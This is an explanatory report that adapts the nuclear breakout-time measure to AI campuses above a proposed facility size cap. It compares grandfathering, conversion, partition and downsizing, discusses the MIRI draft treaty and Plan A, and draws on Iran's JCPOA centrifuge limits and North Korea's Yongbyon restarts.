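# Breakout time from grandfathered, partitioned or downsized AI campuses

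## What are the options for an AI campus above a size cap, and what is breakout time?

Breakout time is a measure from nuclear arms control. It is the time a country that has accepted limits on its nuclear programme would need, after dropping those limits, to have enough material for one bomb. Negotiators of the 2015 Iran deal used it to judge how tight the limits had to be. The same measure could apply to a facility cap, which is an agreed upper limit on the computing capacity or electrical power of any one artificial intelligence (AI) site. No international agreement yet contains such a cap.

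Some sites would already exceed a facility cap when it took effect. Governments could exempt those sites, restrict what their owners run on them, split them into smaller parts or remove chips. Each option would leave infrastructure, even if only an empty hall with a large power supply, that an owner or a state could later use to rebuild the site. The cap would do little if they could rebuild before anyone noticed, for example if rebuilding took two weeks and detection took a month.

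### Inside a gigawatt campus

An AI campus is a single site of one or more buildings whose AI chips can work together on one training run. These chips, called accelerators, are processors built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Operators mount them in racks, which are metal cabinets about the height of a door. The number of accelerators per rack varies a lot. Nvidia's NVL72 holds 72, and the State of AI Report's *Compute Index* counts it as 72 accelerators. The switches, cables and optical parts that join the racks into one machine are called the fabric. Most of the remaining equipment handles electricity and heat. Substations and transformers bring in the power, nearly all of which turns into heat inside the racks, and pumps and chillers remove that heat.

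Developers put so many accelerators in one place because a single chip would take far too long to complete a large training run. They instead spread the run over tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators. The size of a run is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, and a chip's speed in FLOP per second. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses Nvidia's H100 accelerator as its reference chip, at 989 trillion FLOP per second. At that speed, which no chip sustains in practice, a single H100 would need about 32 years for a run of 10^24 FLOP. Outside estimates put the largest runs of 2025 near 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would take the same chip 16,000 years.

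A training run is hard to spread across many accelerators because they must coordinate at every step. Each accelerator works briefly on its own share of the data or its own slice of the model, then exchanges results with the others so that every copy of the model receives the same update before the next step begins. A large run repeats this cycle many thousands of times, and a single slow link can delay every accelerator. Inference, which means running a finished model for users, demands much less of the network. One copy of the model typically fits on a rack or a few racks, and the copies can work independently. Cutting the campus's network fabric therefore badly impairs training and affects inference much less.

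The reference campus is a hypothetical example for comparing ways to treat an oversized site. It draws 1 gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and holds about 432,000 accelerators in 6,000 racks of 72. It is subject to a cap of 100 megawatts, a tenth of what it draws. Estimates for it come from arithmetic rather than published findings.

The reference campus's power and rack figures are consistent. One gigawatt across 6,000 racks is about 167 kilowatts per rack for the whole site. If each rack draws 130 kilowatts, an assumed round figure for this class of hardware, the racks use 780 megawatts, leaving 220 for cooling, electrical losses, storage and ordinary servers. The size of the campus is also realistic. The encyclopedia article *AI datacenter* describes Project Rainier, an Amazon site in Indiana for the models of the AI developer Anthropic, as having seven of an estimated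 30 planned buildings and drawing 2.2 gigawatts. An encyclopedia entry is only a rough guide, but by its figure the reference campus is less than half the size of a project already under construction. In a report on American AI infrastructure, Anthropic says that training frontier models in the United States requires delivering large amounts of energy to specific data centres.

### Proposals for limits on sites

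No international agreement in force in early October 2026 caps the size of an AI facility. Two detailed proposals are similar to a facility cap but differ from it in important ways.

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. Their draft treaty of November 2025, which the United States and China would lead, would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Further training of models that predate the agreement could use at most 10^23 FLOP.

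To support these limits, the draft requires any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. A single NVL72 rack exceeds this threshold. The authors chose 16 because, under optimistic assumptions, a group that size would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP but two years to reach 10^24. The reference campus has 27,000 times as many accelerators, and its newer chips are also faster.

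Above the 16-chip line, the MIRI draft sets no maximum size. Large data centres may stay where they are, under private ownership, as long as they accept monitoring and keep to permitted work such as running old models. Owners of smaller clusters may have to move their chips into bigger sites. The draft would therefore concentrate chips, whereas a facility cap would spread them out. Scher and colleagues favour consolidation because a few large sites are easier to monitor and, if necessary, to disable, which counts against facility caps. A large intact campus is hard to hide, but it can also return quickly to forbidden training.

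A facility cap would also allow much that the MIRI draft forbids. A compliant 100-megawatt site with 43,200 accelerators would pass the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 13 hours, assuming each accelerator is as fast as an H100 and runs at half its capacity. A cap of that size can slow only runs far larger than MIRI's limit, so an agreement would also need rules on use to stop smaller ones.

The other proposal is Plan A, from *AI 2040* (July 2026), a year-by-year scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, presents as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate existing chips and move them into licensed data centres, or "whitesites", which each side's auditors may inspect. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, the planners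 think they could find about 98.5% of existing chips. The monitoring technology would not be ready for another year or two.

Plan A's caps on computing capacity apply worldwide and by type of use. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* describes a cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents for consumer services that keep no record of what users type, and far higher caps for services that offer less privacy.

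Neither proposal is close to adoption. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not exist. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that members of the Plan A team individually give the plan a 3 to 15% chance of happening. It also cites their estimate that the deal, once made, would have roughly a 48% chance of collapse or serious impairment within ten years. Given those odds, the state in which an agreement leaves the hardware deserves as much attention as the rules it imposes.

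### Four ways to treat an oversized campus

Arms treaties have often set limits below what the parties already owned. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the naval powers to scrap dozens of capital ships. Scrapping is the most severe option for an AI campus above a size cap, and there are milder ones.

Grandfathering lets a campus that predates the cap keep its size, with or without conditions. The reference campus would keep all 6,000 racks running, and the only change would be an annex entry that names the site and perhaps forbids the owner to add racks. Owners would press hard for this, since few would volunteer to idle equipment they had just paid for. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in June 2026, put that year's spending on computing clusters by the biggest American technology companies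 at about $670 billion.

Conversion also keeps the campus intact but allows only some uses. All 432,000 accelerators keep running models that finished training before the cap, to answer questions from the public, while inspectors check that nobody trains a new model. Only software and rules prevent training, since the hardware is still capable of it.

Partition divides the campus's network fabric so that each part falls under the cap. At the reference campus, technicians remove the optical links between ten blocks of 600 racks, and each block of 43,200 accelerators then runs separately on 100 megawatts. Some sites could be partitioned by building. If Project Rainier's 2.2 gigawatts were spread evenly over 30 buildings, each building would draw about 73 megawatts and meet a 100-megawatt cap without alteration.

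Whether partition satisfies an agreement depends on the agreement's wording. The MIRI text counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, or if links totaling more than 25 gigabits per second connect their host machines. Under that definition, ten disconnected blocks on one site are still a single cluster. To allow partition, a facility cap has to define a facility by its connections, regardless of location.

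Downsizing means switching off, storing, removing or destroying accelerators until the campus falls under the cap. For example, an operator might move 5,400 of its 6,000 racks to a sealed warehouse, leaving a hall that is nine-tenths empty but still has working power and cooling. Some forms of downsizing are much easier to reverse than others. An operator can turn a switched-off rack back on in place, but a destroyed one needs a replacement from a factory. The MIRI draft treats broken and surplus chips as functional until inspectors have certified their destruction. It also provides for limits on yearly chip production, so that no party can build up a stock that would let it return above the cap sooner.

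An agreement could combine these measures. The MIRI draft already allows several at one site: restricting it to approved uses, limiting the speed of links between chips, and, where monitoring cannot give enough assurance, powering it down completely under continuous checks.

### The times that make up a breakout

A breakout begins with the first physical or technical step of reversal, such as a technician plugging a cable back in or an operator loading training software onto a converted campus. Restoration time runs from that step until the campus can train at full scale again. Run time is how long the forbidden training run takes on the available capacity. Breakout time runs from the first step of reversal to the end of the forbidden run.

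It makes sense to measure breakout time to the end of the training run, because a trained model is a set of files that its owner can copy to other sites. Until the run ends, other parties can prevent the model from being completed by stopping one campus. Afterwards they would have to control its use wherever it runs, which Scher and colleagues expect to require far more invasive measures.

For other parties, the important figure is how much breakout time remains when they learn of the reversal. Detection time runs from the first step of reversal until they know of it. This includes any time officials spend arguing about whether a strange power reading indicates a reversal or an accounting error. Warning time is breakout time minus detection time. Response time is how long the other parties need to decide on an effective response and carry it out.

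Suppose the owner of a partitioned campus spends 30 days rejoining it and then trains a model for 80 days. Other governments find out on day 20.

| Day | Event | What it fixes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Technicians reconnect the first cable | Start of restoration, detection and breakout time |
| 20 | Other governments know | Detection time: 20 days |
| 30 | The whole campus can train again | Restoration time: 30 days |
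| 110 | The forbidden run ends | Run time: 80 days; breakout time: 110 days |

Warning time here is 110 − 20 = 90 days. If the other governments need 60 days to respond, their response takes effect on day 80, 30 days before the model is finished. If they need 120 days, it takes effect on day 140, 30 days after the model is finished. If they had learned of the reversal only on day 130, warning time would have been −20 days, and they could not have stopped the run because it would already have finished.

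Training can also start before restoration is finished. If half the campus is ready on day 10 and starts training then, it does ten full-capacity days' worth of work by day 30. That leaves seventy days' worth, so the run ends on day 100 instead of day 110. Adding restoration time to run time therefore overstates breakout time whenever an owner can begin with part of the machine.

Response time is the least technical of these quantities and may be the hardest to shorten. Plan A would enable each of its two main parties to destroy the other's computing capacity, but only by losing its own, so a response might be quick to carry out but slow to decide on. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes short of such destruction. It adds that radar can show a missile launch, while the sign of a dangerous AI project would be more like the verdict of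 a panel of experts known for disagreeing. A reply from the plan's side conceded that governments would have to muddle through case by case, but held that this would still improve on the present. Even so, governments could spend much of the warning time arguing.

Scher and colleagues see the same weakness in their own draft. Because it lets existing chips survive, a country that decided to violate it might succeed before others could act. They write that rebuilding might take a decade or more if governments decommissioned the chips and the industry that makes them. They left the chips in place anyway so that people could keep using today's AI models, and they rely on verification and the will to enforce.

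## How is breakout time worked out in nuclear agreements?

Like Scher and colleagues, the negotiators of the 2015 Iran deal had to choose between destroying surplus equipment and keeping it under inspection, and they kept most of it. Analysts calculate the remaining breakout time from how much weapon-grade uranium a bomb needs, how much work it takes to enrich that uranium, how fast the country's centrifuges can do the work, and how much of the work its existing uranium stock saves.

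### From uranium to a number of months

About 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope used in uranium bombs. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 to a few per cent for most power reactors and to about 90% for a standard weapon. Iran enriches with gas centrifuges, which spin uranium hexafluoride gas so fast that the heavier molecules collect towards the wall. One centrifuge separates very little, so engineers connect many into a cascade.

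The goal quantity comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) sets a "significant quantity" of highly enriched uranium at 25 kilograms of uranium-235, roughly the amount at which nobody can rule out a bomb, allowing for manufacturing losses. At 90% enrichment, that is 27.8 kilograms of uranium. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks* instead uses 25 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium, about a tenth less.

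Engineers measure the work of enrichment in separative work units, or SWU. If a plant turns F kilograms of feed into P kilograms of product and W kilograms of waste, called tails, the work is:

SWU = P × V(product) + W × V(tails) − F × V(feed), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

Here x is the fraction of uranium-235. Suppose a plant makes one kilogram of uranium enriched to 90% from 3.67% feed and leaves tails of 0.4%. Since no uranium-235 is lost, it needs 27.4 kilograms of feed and leaves 26.4 kilograms of tails. V is 1.758 for the product, 5.473 for the tails and 3.028 for the feed, so the work comes to about 63.3 SWU. The Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout* gives the same result from a spreadsheet by the physicist Richard Garwin. The spreadsheet gives 170.42 SWU per kilogram for natural uranium feed and 17.70 for 19.75% feed.

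The head start from enriched feed is much larger than one would guess from the percentages. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. At 3.67% uranium-235 there are 26, and at 19.75% there are four, so enriching uranium to reactor grade removes most of the uranium-238. Uranium at 3.67% has already had 63% of the enrichment work needed to reach weapon grade, and uranium at 19.75% has had 90%.

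Iran's first-generation centrifuge, the IR-1, does about 1 SWU a year. The Washington Institute puts the later IR-2m at three to five. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020), the IR-1 figure is fairly secure because inspectors have reported on the machine for more than a decade. The United States also reportedly has its own cascade of IR-1s, which it uses to check its assumptions. Outsiders know less about the advanced models.

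The last step is to divide the separative work one bomb needs by the centrifuges' yearly output. Making enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb from natural uranium takes about 4,730 SWU (27.8 × 170.42). Olli Heinonen, a former IAEA official, calculated the time for 9,000 working IR-1s, which had been averaging 0.75 to 1 SWU a year each. At 1 SWU each, they would take a little over six months (4,730 ÷ 9,000 = 0.53 years), and Heinonen estimated six to seven. But Iran also had about 10 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, and one bomb requires only about 1.1 tonnes of gas at 3.67%. Starting from that gas cuts the work to about 1,760 SWU and the time to 2.3 months.

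### The limits of 2015

Iran made the deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. The White House's *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, a fact sheet on the framework that preceded the final text, gave the main limits. Iran would go from about 19,000 installed centrifuges to 6,104, all IR-1s, of which 5,060 would enrich uranium. The other 1,044 would stay at Fordow, an underground site that would hold no nuclear material for 15 years. Iran would cut its stock of low-enriched uranium from about 10,000 kilograms to 300, enriched to no more than 3.67%. The limit on centrifuges would last ten years and the limit on the stock 15.

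The table applies the division above to these terms and assumes an ideal plant. The shorter time in each row is based on 1 SWU per IR-1, and the longer time on 0.75.

| IR-1s enriching | Stock at 3.67% | Work for one bomb's worth | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | More than enough | 1,760 SWU | 2.3–3.1 months |
| 5,060 | More than enough | 1,760 SWU | 4.2–5.6 months |
| 9,000 | 300 kg | 3,940 SWU | 5.3–7.0 months |
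| 5,060 | 300 kg | 3,940 SWU | 9.3–12.5 months |

The work more than doubles in the lower rows because 300 kilograms of the gas contains about 203 kilograms of uranium, which yields only 7.4 kilograms at weapon grade. The other 20.4 kilograms must come from natural uranium. Shrinking the stock therefore added slightly more time than idling the machines, and neither limit alone would have given more than about seven months.

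The first row matches the White House's estimate of two to three months before the deal. The last row reaches its "at least one year" only if the machines perform at the low end. Real calculations also allow for delays and losses that the table omits. The Arms Control Association lists the time Iran would need to rearrange its cascades for higher enrichment, the machines that would break in the process, and the material it would waste. Other assumptions shorten the estimate. If all 19,000 installed centrifuges had been running at IR-1 rates, the first row would fall to between 1.1 and 1.5 months, and Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Potential before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* estimated less than two months. A breakout estimate is perhaps accurate to within a factor of two, and is less accurate where advanced machines are involved.

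The Obama administration set the one-year figure as a goal for the talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *News Analysis* of the framework. Negotiators can work backwards from such a goal to a limit on centrifuges. With a 300-kilogram stock and 0.75 SWU per machine per year, about 5,250 IR-1 centrifuges would take a year to do the work, which is close to the number in the deal.

Supporters valued the year because it gave other countries time to respond if Iran tried to build a bomb quickly. Those countries would have to notice the breach, agree on what it meant, apply pressure and, if pressure failed, use force. Only small parts of this process had a fixed length. The deal's technical annex, *Annex I* (published by the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service), allowed up to 24 days for a dispute over access to undeclared sites: 14 for Iran and the inspectors to reach an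 arrangement, seven more for the commission of the deal's members to advise, and three for Iran to comply. No similar timetable could cover a decision to bomb a facility, so the choice of a full year was a political judgement about how slowly governments act.

Critics objected that a one-year breakout time was too short and would last only a decade. According to the Belfer Center's *Iran's Breakout Time Drops Below Administration Benchmarks*, a leaked Iranian plan to install advanced centrifuges after about ten years would have cut breakout time to a few weeks or less.

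### The dispute over stored centrifuges

The one-year estimate depends heavily on what one assumes about the roughly 13,000 centrifuges that Iran disconnected, which the deal left intact. Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline* lists about 10,000 IR-1s and 1,000 IR-2ms among the machines removed from Natanz, the main enrichment site. Iran stored them in Hall B of the same plant, along with pipework, valves and the devices that control the machines' speed. The EEAS text provides for continuous IAEA monitoring of this store for 15 years, and for electronic seals that report their status to inspectors. Iran could take out an IR-1 only to replace a failed one, after the IAEA had confirmed the failure.

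The same annex required more drastic measures for some other equipment. Iran had to remove the core vessel from the unfinished Arak reactor, which could have produced plutonium, and fill the vessel's openings with concrete. It also had to take the rotors out of one test cascade and inject epoxy resin into the pipes.

In the Jerusalem Post's *Ex-IAEA official to 'Post': Iran cutting nuclear breakout time by two months*, Heinonen estimated that adding 5,000 stored IR-1s would halve the enrichment time from twelve months to six, but that installing them would take two or three months, for a total of eight or nine. With 1,000 stored IR-2ms as well, he expected a total of seven to eight months. These estimates may still be too long, because adding installation time to enrichment time leaves out the work the original machines could do during installation. If the original 5,000 kept enriching throughout,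 the total without the IR-2ms would be 7 to 7.5 months.

Advanced centrifuges matter so much because a country needs to install far fewer of them. A thousand IR-2ms, at 4 or 5 SWU each, nearly match the entire permitted plant. JINSA (2022), an American security think tank critical of the deal, used this argument to oppose reviving the JCPOA on its old terms. It estimated that breakout would take 6.5 months with advanced centrifuges in storage, and Iran's engineers had by then learned a lot from running such machines.

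Most of the uncertainty here comes from how quickly Iran could install centrifuges. According to the Belfer Center, Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, claimed that Iran could restore its earlier enrichment capacity within 45 days. He had a reason to exaggerate, since he was warning the other parties to honour their commitments. If Iran did meet his schedule, breakout would take roughly six to eight months on the table's assumptions. The blog post *Coming Up Short* estimates four to five months for a more pessimistic case, in which Iran installs six cascades a month of machines rated at 6 SWU. That case is hypothetical, but it illustrates that allowing only a few machines does little to lengthen breakout time if more can be added quickly.

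The Institute for Science and International Security, founded by former weapons inspector David Albright, reported that one way a renewed deal could compensate for Iran's progress was by destroying advanced centrifuges "rather than mothballing" them. JNS covered the report in *Iran accelerated its deployment of advanced centrifuges*.

Defenders of the deal relied mainly on monitoring. The White House emphasised that inspectors would watch the stored equipment continuously and that Iran could use it only for replacements. The Arms Control Association argued that the deal's intrusive inspections made detection more likely. If so, inspectors would learn of a breakout when the first machine left Hall B, long before it enriched anything. Sealed storage has this advantage over leaving idle machines in place, where an operator has less to do before enrichment begins.

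The defenders' case does not refute the critics' arithmetic. If inspectors notice within a day or two, a seven-month breakout leaves almost seven months of warning, while destroying the machines would have left almost twelve. The defenders' case is strongest for someone who thinks seven months is enough. Iran began to breach the deal's limits in May 2019, a year after the United States had left it, and this tested the assumptions about speed.

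### Weapons, intentions and secret sites

Breakout time ends when the country has enough weapon-grade uranium for a bomb, usually still as a gas. Iran would then have to turn the gas into metal, shape the core, assemble the device around it and fit the result to a missile. The Arms Control Association cites former American officials who thought this would take about a year, and a leaked Israeli assessment that put the time to build a bomb at about two years. However, Iran could do some of this work in advance, and it is easier to hide than a plant full of centrifuges. Ending breakout time at the material is a cautious choice, since producing it is the last stage that outsiders can measure with much confidence.

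Breakout time also measures a country's ability, not its intention. By June 2020, estimates of Iran's breakout time had fallen from about twelve months to between three and six, yet the US State Department saw no sign that Iran was working on a weapon. The Arms Control Association adds that a country is unlikely to accept the consequences of breakout for one untested bomb. Building several would require more material and take longer.

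A more serious gap is that the calculation counts only the capacity of machines that other governments know about. In a sneak-out, the covert alternative to breakout, the country produces its weapon-grade uranium in secret, either at an undeclared plant or by diverting small amounts of material from declared ones, and hopes to finish before anyone finds out. American officials treated this as a separate problem. A US statement reproduced by the United States Institute of Peace lists a covert pathway to a weapon alongside two through the known enrichment sites and one through the Arak reactor.

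The deal addressed sneak-out by monitoring the supplies that a secret plant would need. Inspectors would track Iran's uranium ore concentrate for 25 years and its production of centrifuge rotor tubes and bellows for 20 years. To supply a secret plant, Iran would then have to get uranium and centrifuges from outside these monitored supplies or divert them without inspectors noticing. This monitoring doesn't give an estimate of how many months sneak-out would take. A long breakout time at declared sites can make sneak-out more attractive if the country thinks it can keep the plant secret.

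### How often inspectors need to look

The IAEA had a related timing problem long before the Iran deal. It has to visit sites often enough to discover missing material before a country can turn it into a weapon. For this the agency uses conversion time, which is how long it takes to turn a given material into the metal parts of a bomb. The IAEA glossary gives these estimates:

| Starting material | Conversion time |
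|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days |
| Pure compounds of either, such as oxides | 1–3 weeks |
| Either one in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 3–12 months |

These times assume that a country already has the necessary factories, has tested its processes, and has built and tested the other parts of the weapon. The times leave out transport and final assembly. Breakout estimates for Iran make no such assumption about weapon work, because they stop before it starts. The two measures are therefore hard to compare directly, and anyone who adds them together should check that the country has made the assumed preparations.

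Conversion time determines how quickly inspectors should detect a diversion. In an earlier edition of its glossary, the IAEA defined detection time as the longest period that may pass between a diversion and its detection. This is a target for inspectors, whereas a breakout calculation uses the time detection actually takes. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the agency's rule that the target should roughly equal conversion time. A longer target may be acceptable where the agency has concluded that a country has no undeclared material or activities.

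The result is a timeliness goal, which sets how often inspectors must check for an abrupt diversion of one significant quantity. Going by the table, checks on highly enriched uranium oxide should be a few weeks apart, while checks on low-enriched uranium can be months apart. Since 2014 the agency has based each country's inspection plan on how that country could plausibly acquire weapon material.

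The JCPOA gave inspectors daily access to Natanz on request, although the plant was to hold only low-enriched uranium and conversion time alone would have allowed months between checks. A centrifuge plant warrants the stricter schedule because it can enrich low-enriched uranium to weapon grade on site.

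## How fast was stored, frozen or disabled nuclear equipment brought back?

The estimates for Iran's stored centrifuges were forecasts, but there are a few actual cases to compare them with. North Korea twice restarted equipment at Yongbyon, its main nuclear site, after agreeing to shut it down, and Iran restarted idle centrifuges in 2019. Nobody has reversed the pouring of concrete into the vessel of Iran's Arak reactor or the removal of Libya's nuclear equipment in 2004.

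A freeze under seal roughly corresponds to powering down an AI campus in place, disablement to cutting its network fabric, and removal to shipping its accelerators abroad.

| Measure | Site | Time from announcement to operation | How outsiders learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze under seal | Yongbyon reactor, 2002–03 | 11 weeks | Letter to the IAEA |
| Disablement | Yongbyon reprocessing plant, 2009 | 11 days, by North Korea's account | Notice to inspectors |
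| Disablement | Yongbyon reactor, 2013 | Nearly 5 months | Public statement, then satellite images |
| Idle machines left in place | Fordow, 2019 | 4 days | Public statement, then inspectors |
| Concrete in one vessel | Arak, from 2016 | Never operated | – |
| Removal abroad | Libya, from 2004 | Never rebuilt | – |

The restoration times start when a government announced its decision, because outsiders don't know when it privately decided. Work could have begun before the announcement, so the true times may be longer.

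### Eight years under seal

North Korea's Yongbyon site makes plutonium, which can replace highly enriched uranium in a bomb. A small reactor, rated at 5 megawatts electric, irradiates uranium fuel rods and turns a little of the uranium into plutonium. A reprocessing plant then dissolves the used rods and separates the plutonium. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, the Agreed Framework, North Korea froze the reactor, the reprocessing plant, the fuel factory and two larger reactors still under construction. IAEA inspectors stayed at the site throughout the freeze.

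According to the IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People’s Republic of Korea* (2002), North Korea wrote on 12 December 2002 that it was lifting the freeze and asked the agency to remove its seals and cameras. On 21 December it began cutting the seals, starting at the reactor, and by the 24th it had reached the reprocessing plant. It told the inspectors that the reactor would restart within one to two months, then ordered them out. The last two inspectors were due to leave on 31 December.

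North Korea roughly kept to that schedule. On 26 February 2003, 76 days after the letter, American officials said the reactor had restarted within the past 24 hours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *North Korea Restarts Reactor*. Loading fuel was probably much of the work. PBS NewsHour's *North Korea Moves Fuel to Reopened Reactor* (2002) reports that workers had moved about 1,000 fresh rods to the reactor by 26 December, and a full load is about 8,000.

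The reprocessing plant was the more urgent concern, because some 8,000 used rods from before the freeze lay in a pond at the reactor. A restarted reactor needs about a year to make one bomb's worth of plutonium, but these rods already contained plutonium. American officials saw no sign of reprocessing in late February. The Institute for Science and International Security's *March 2003 Satellite Photos of Yongbyon Facilities* (2003) also shows no obvious activity at the reprocessing plant, though it shows steam at the reactor. But North Korea later said it had finished reprocessing all the rods by the end of June, about six months after it cut the seals. The IAEA could not confirm this, but its *Application des garanties en République populaire démocratique de Corée* (2011) notes that Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, saw a sample in January 2004 that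 looked like plutonium metal.

The freeze therefore preserved a stock of half-finished material as well as the machines.

After eight years of neglect during the freeze, one section of the fuel factory had decayed so badly that North Korea abandoned the building. Construction of the two larger reactors never resumed. These parts of the site mattered least for a quick restart.

### Disablement after 2007

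North Korea shut Yongbyon again in July 2007 under an agreement with the United States and four other countries, and this time also agreed to disable the site. Disabling meant making a restart "more difficult, but not impossible", according to *Report of Visit to the Democratic People’s Republic of North Korea (DPRK)* (Hecker, 2008). Yongbyon's managers listed twelve disabling steps. Workers took furnaces, tanks and lathes out of the fuel factory, cut pipes in the reactor's cooling loop and stripped the inside of its cooling tower. At the reprocessing plant, they removed the motors used to move and cut up spent fuel and severed two of four steam lines.

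The workers stored all the equipment they removed. They also left the core of the reprocessing plant intact, partly because it held about 80 cubic metres of highly radioactive waste that would need treatment. They therefore did the least to disable the plant that could produce plutonium soonest.

Hecker estimated that restarting everything would take six to 12 months, or 12 to 18 months if North Korea finished unloading the reactor and disabled or sold its fresh fuel. North Korea had not done this when it halted the work in August 2008 in a dispute over verification, but it had demolished the cooling tower in front of invited reporters (World Nuclear News, *Yongbyon cooling tower demolished*).

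The reprocessing plant was the first of North Korea's disabled facilities to come back. *North Korea Moves to Restart Key Nuclear Plant* (Crail, 2008) reports that North Korea threatened on 26 August to restore the facilities. Within a month it had started moving equipment out of storage and told the IAEA it would introduce nuclear material in a week. Hecker now thought the plant could restart "a month or so" after the equipment was back in place. North Korea didn't carry out the threat that autumn, and the IAEA later confirmed that no reprocessing took place before April 2009.

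On 14 April 2009, after the UN Security Council condemned a North Korean rocket launch, the government told inspectors that it would reactivate every facility. The inspectors left two days later. On 25 April, eleven days after giving notice, the government announced that reprocessing had begun. That is fast, but the only evidence for the start date is North Korea's own statement. Staff had also practised the reassembly the previous autumn, so a first attempt would probably have taken longer.

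North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon took over four years to bring back. In 2011 the IAEA still saw no sign that the cooling tower was being rebuilt. On 2 April 2013 North Korea announced that it would restart the reactor. The IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People’s Republic of Korea* (2013) describes satellite images from March to June of that year showing new trenches that appeared to be for cooling pipes. 38 North, a website that studies satellite images of the country, explained in *Nuclear Safety Problems at North Korea’s Yongbyon Nuclear Facility?* (2014) that workers had joined the tower's old pipes to the cooling system of a new reactor being built nearby and discharged the hot water into the river.

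From late August 2013, IAEA images showed steam and cooling water at the reactor, according to the American broadcaster VOA. North Korea had thus needed about five months of pipe-laying to make up for the demolition of the tower, the most public step of the whole process. Hecker had warned before the demolition that North Korea might find another way to release the steam. The improvised system had drawbacks. 38 North's *North Korea’s Yongbyon Nuclear Facility* (2014) reports an interruption in the reactor's operation in 2014 and repairs to a dam on the river.

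It is unclear why North Korea waited until 2013. Fuel may have been part of the reason, since the country had finished rods for less than a quarter of a load, and Hecker thought making the rest usable would take close to a year. Even with the cooling work added, that explains less than half of the delay.

North Korea may have preferred another route to bomb material. In November 2010 it showed Hecker's group about 2,000 centrifuges in a building of the old fuel factory, and said that construction had started in April 2009, just after the inspectors left. The claimed capacity was 8,000 SWU a year. Starting from natural uranium, that could make enough weapon-grade material for about 1.7 bombs a year, against roughly one from the reactor, although North Korean officials said the plant made only low-enriched uranium. North Korea had apparently replaced the disabled capacity with greater capacity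 in 19 months. It had bought some of the technology earlier through a smuggling network, and the disablement steps did not prevent it from using that technology.

### Iran's idle machines and growing stock

Iran breached the 2015 deal in stages and mostly in public, to put pressure on the other parties. It therefore took longer than it needed to.

The quickest step was at Fordow, where 1,044 IR-1 centrifuges had stood without uranium since the deal took effect. On 5 November 2019 President Hassan Rouhani announced that Iran would feed uranium gas into them. Enrichment began on 9 November, and IAEA inspectors, who still had regular access, reported it within days. The centrifuges were still installed, so the operators only had to bring in a cylinder of gas, connect it and prepare the pipework.

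Installing machines was slower. In November 2020 Iran started enriching with a cascade of 174 IR-2ms in the underground hall at Natanz. A law passed that December required its atomic energy organisation to have at least 1,000 running within three months. By early February 2021 Iran reported only two cascades, or 348 machines, in operation, though it had about 1,000 in storage when the deal began. That is far slower than the six cascades a month assumed in *Coming Up Short*. But Iran was negotiating at the time and sabotage had damaged one of its centrifuge workshops, so the slow pace doesn't refute that estimate. Iran also never tried to reinstall all of its stored IR-1s at once, so Salehi's claim of 45 days remains untested.

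Iran's breakout time nevertheless fell from about 12 months in 2018 to about 12 days, Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress in February 2023. The returned centrifuges explain only part of this drop, because Iran had also started enriching uranium to 60% in April 2021. By the formula used for the 2015 limits, producing one bomb's worth of 90% uranium takes about 4,730 SWU from natural uranium, but only about 62 SWU from 60% material if the tails are 20%. A thousand IR-2ms at 4 SWU a year each could do 62 SWU of work in six days.

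This also limited the value of a late offer to freeze the stock. In November 2024 Iran prepared to stop adding to its stock of uranium enriched to 60%. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2024) judged that the step would be easy to reverse and would not affect current breakout estimates. The freeze would have worked like grandfathering, since Iran would have kept all its existing material.

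### Concrete at Arak and removal from Libya

Iran filled the Arak reactor's core vessel with concrete in January 2016, making it unusable. Three years later, Salehi said on Iranian television that Iran had secretly bought spare tubes of the same kind as those it had filled.

The spare tubes alone could not have replaced the vessel, and Salehi may have been exaggerating again. Iran never finished the reactor, which Israel bombed in June 2025. Iran had also been working with foreign partners on a redesigned core that would make less plutonium, so the long delay doesn't measure how fast it could have restored the old design. The spare tubes still matter because inspectors had verified the destruction of the parts they knew about but had no count of any others.

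Libya gave up much more. In the months after it renounced its weapons programme in December 2003, American and British teams shipped its centrifuge equipment and weapon designs abroad. Libya never rebuilt the programme. Libya's is the only one of these cases in which the equipment left the country.

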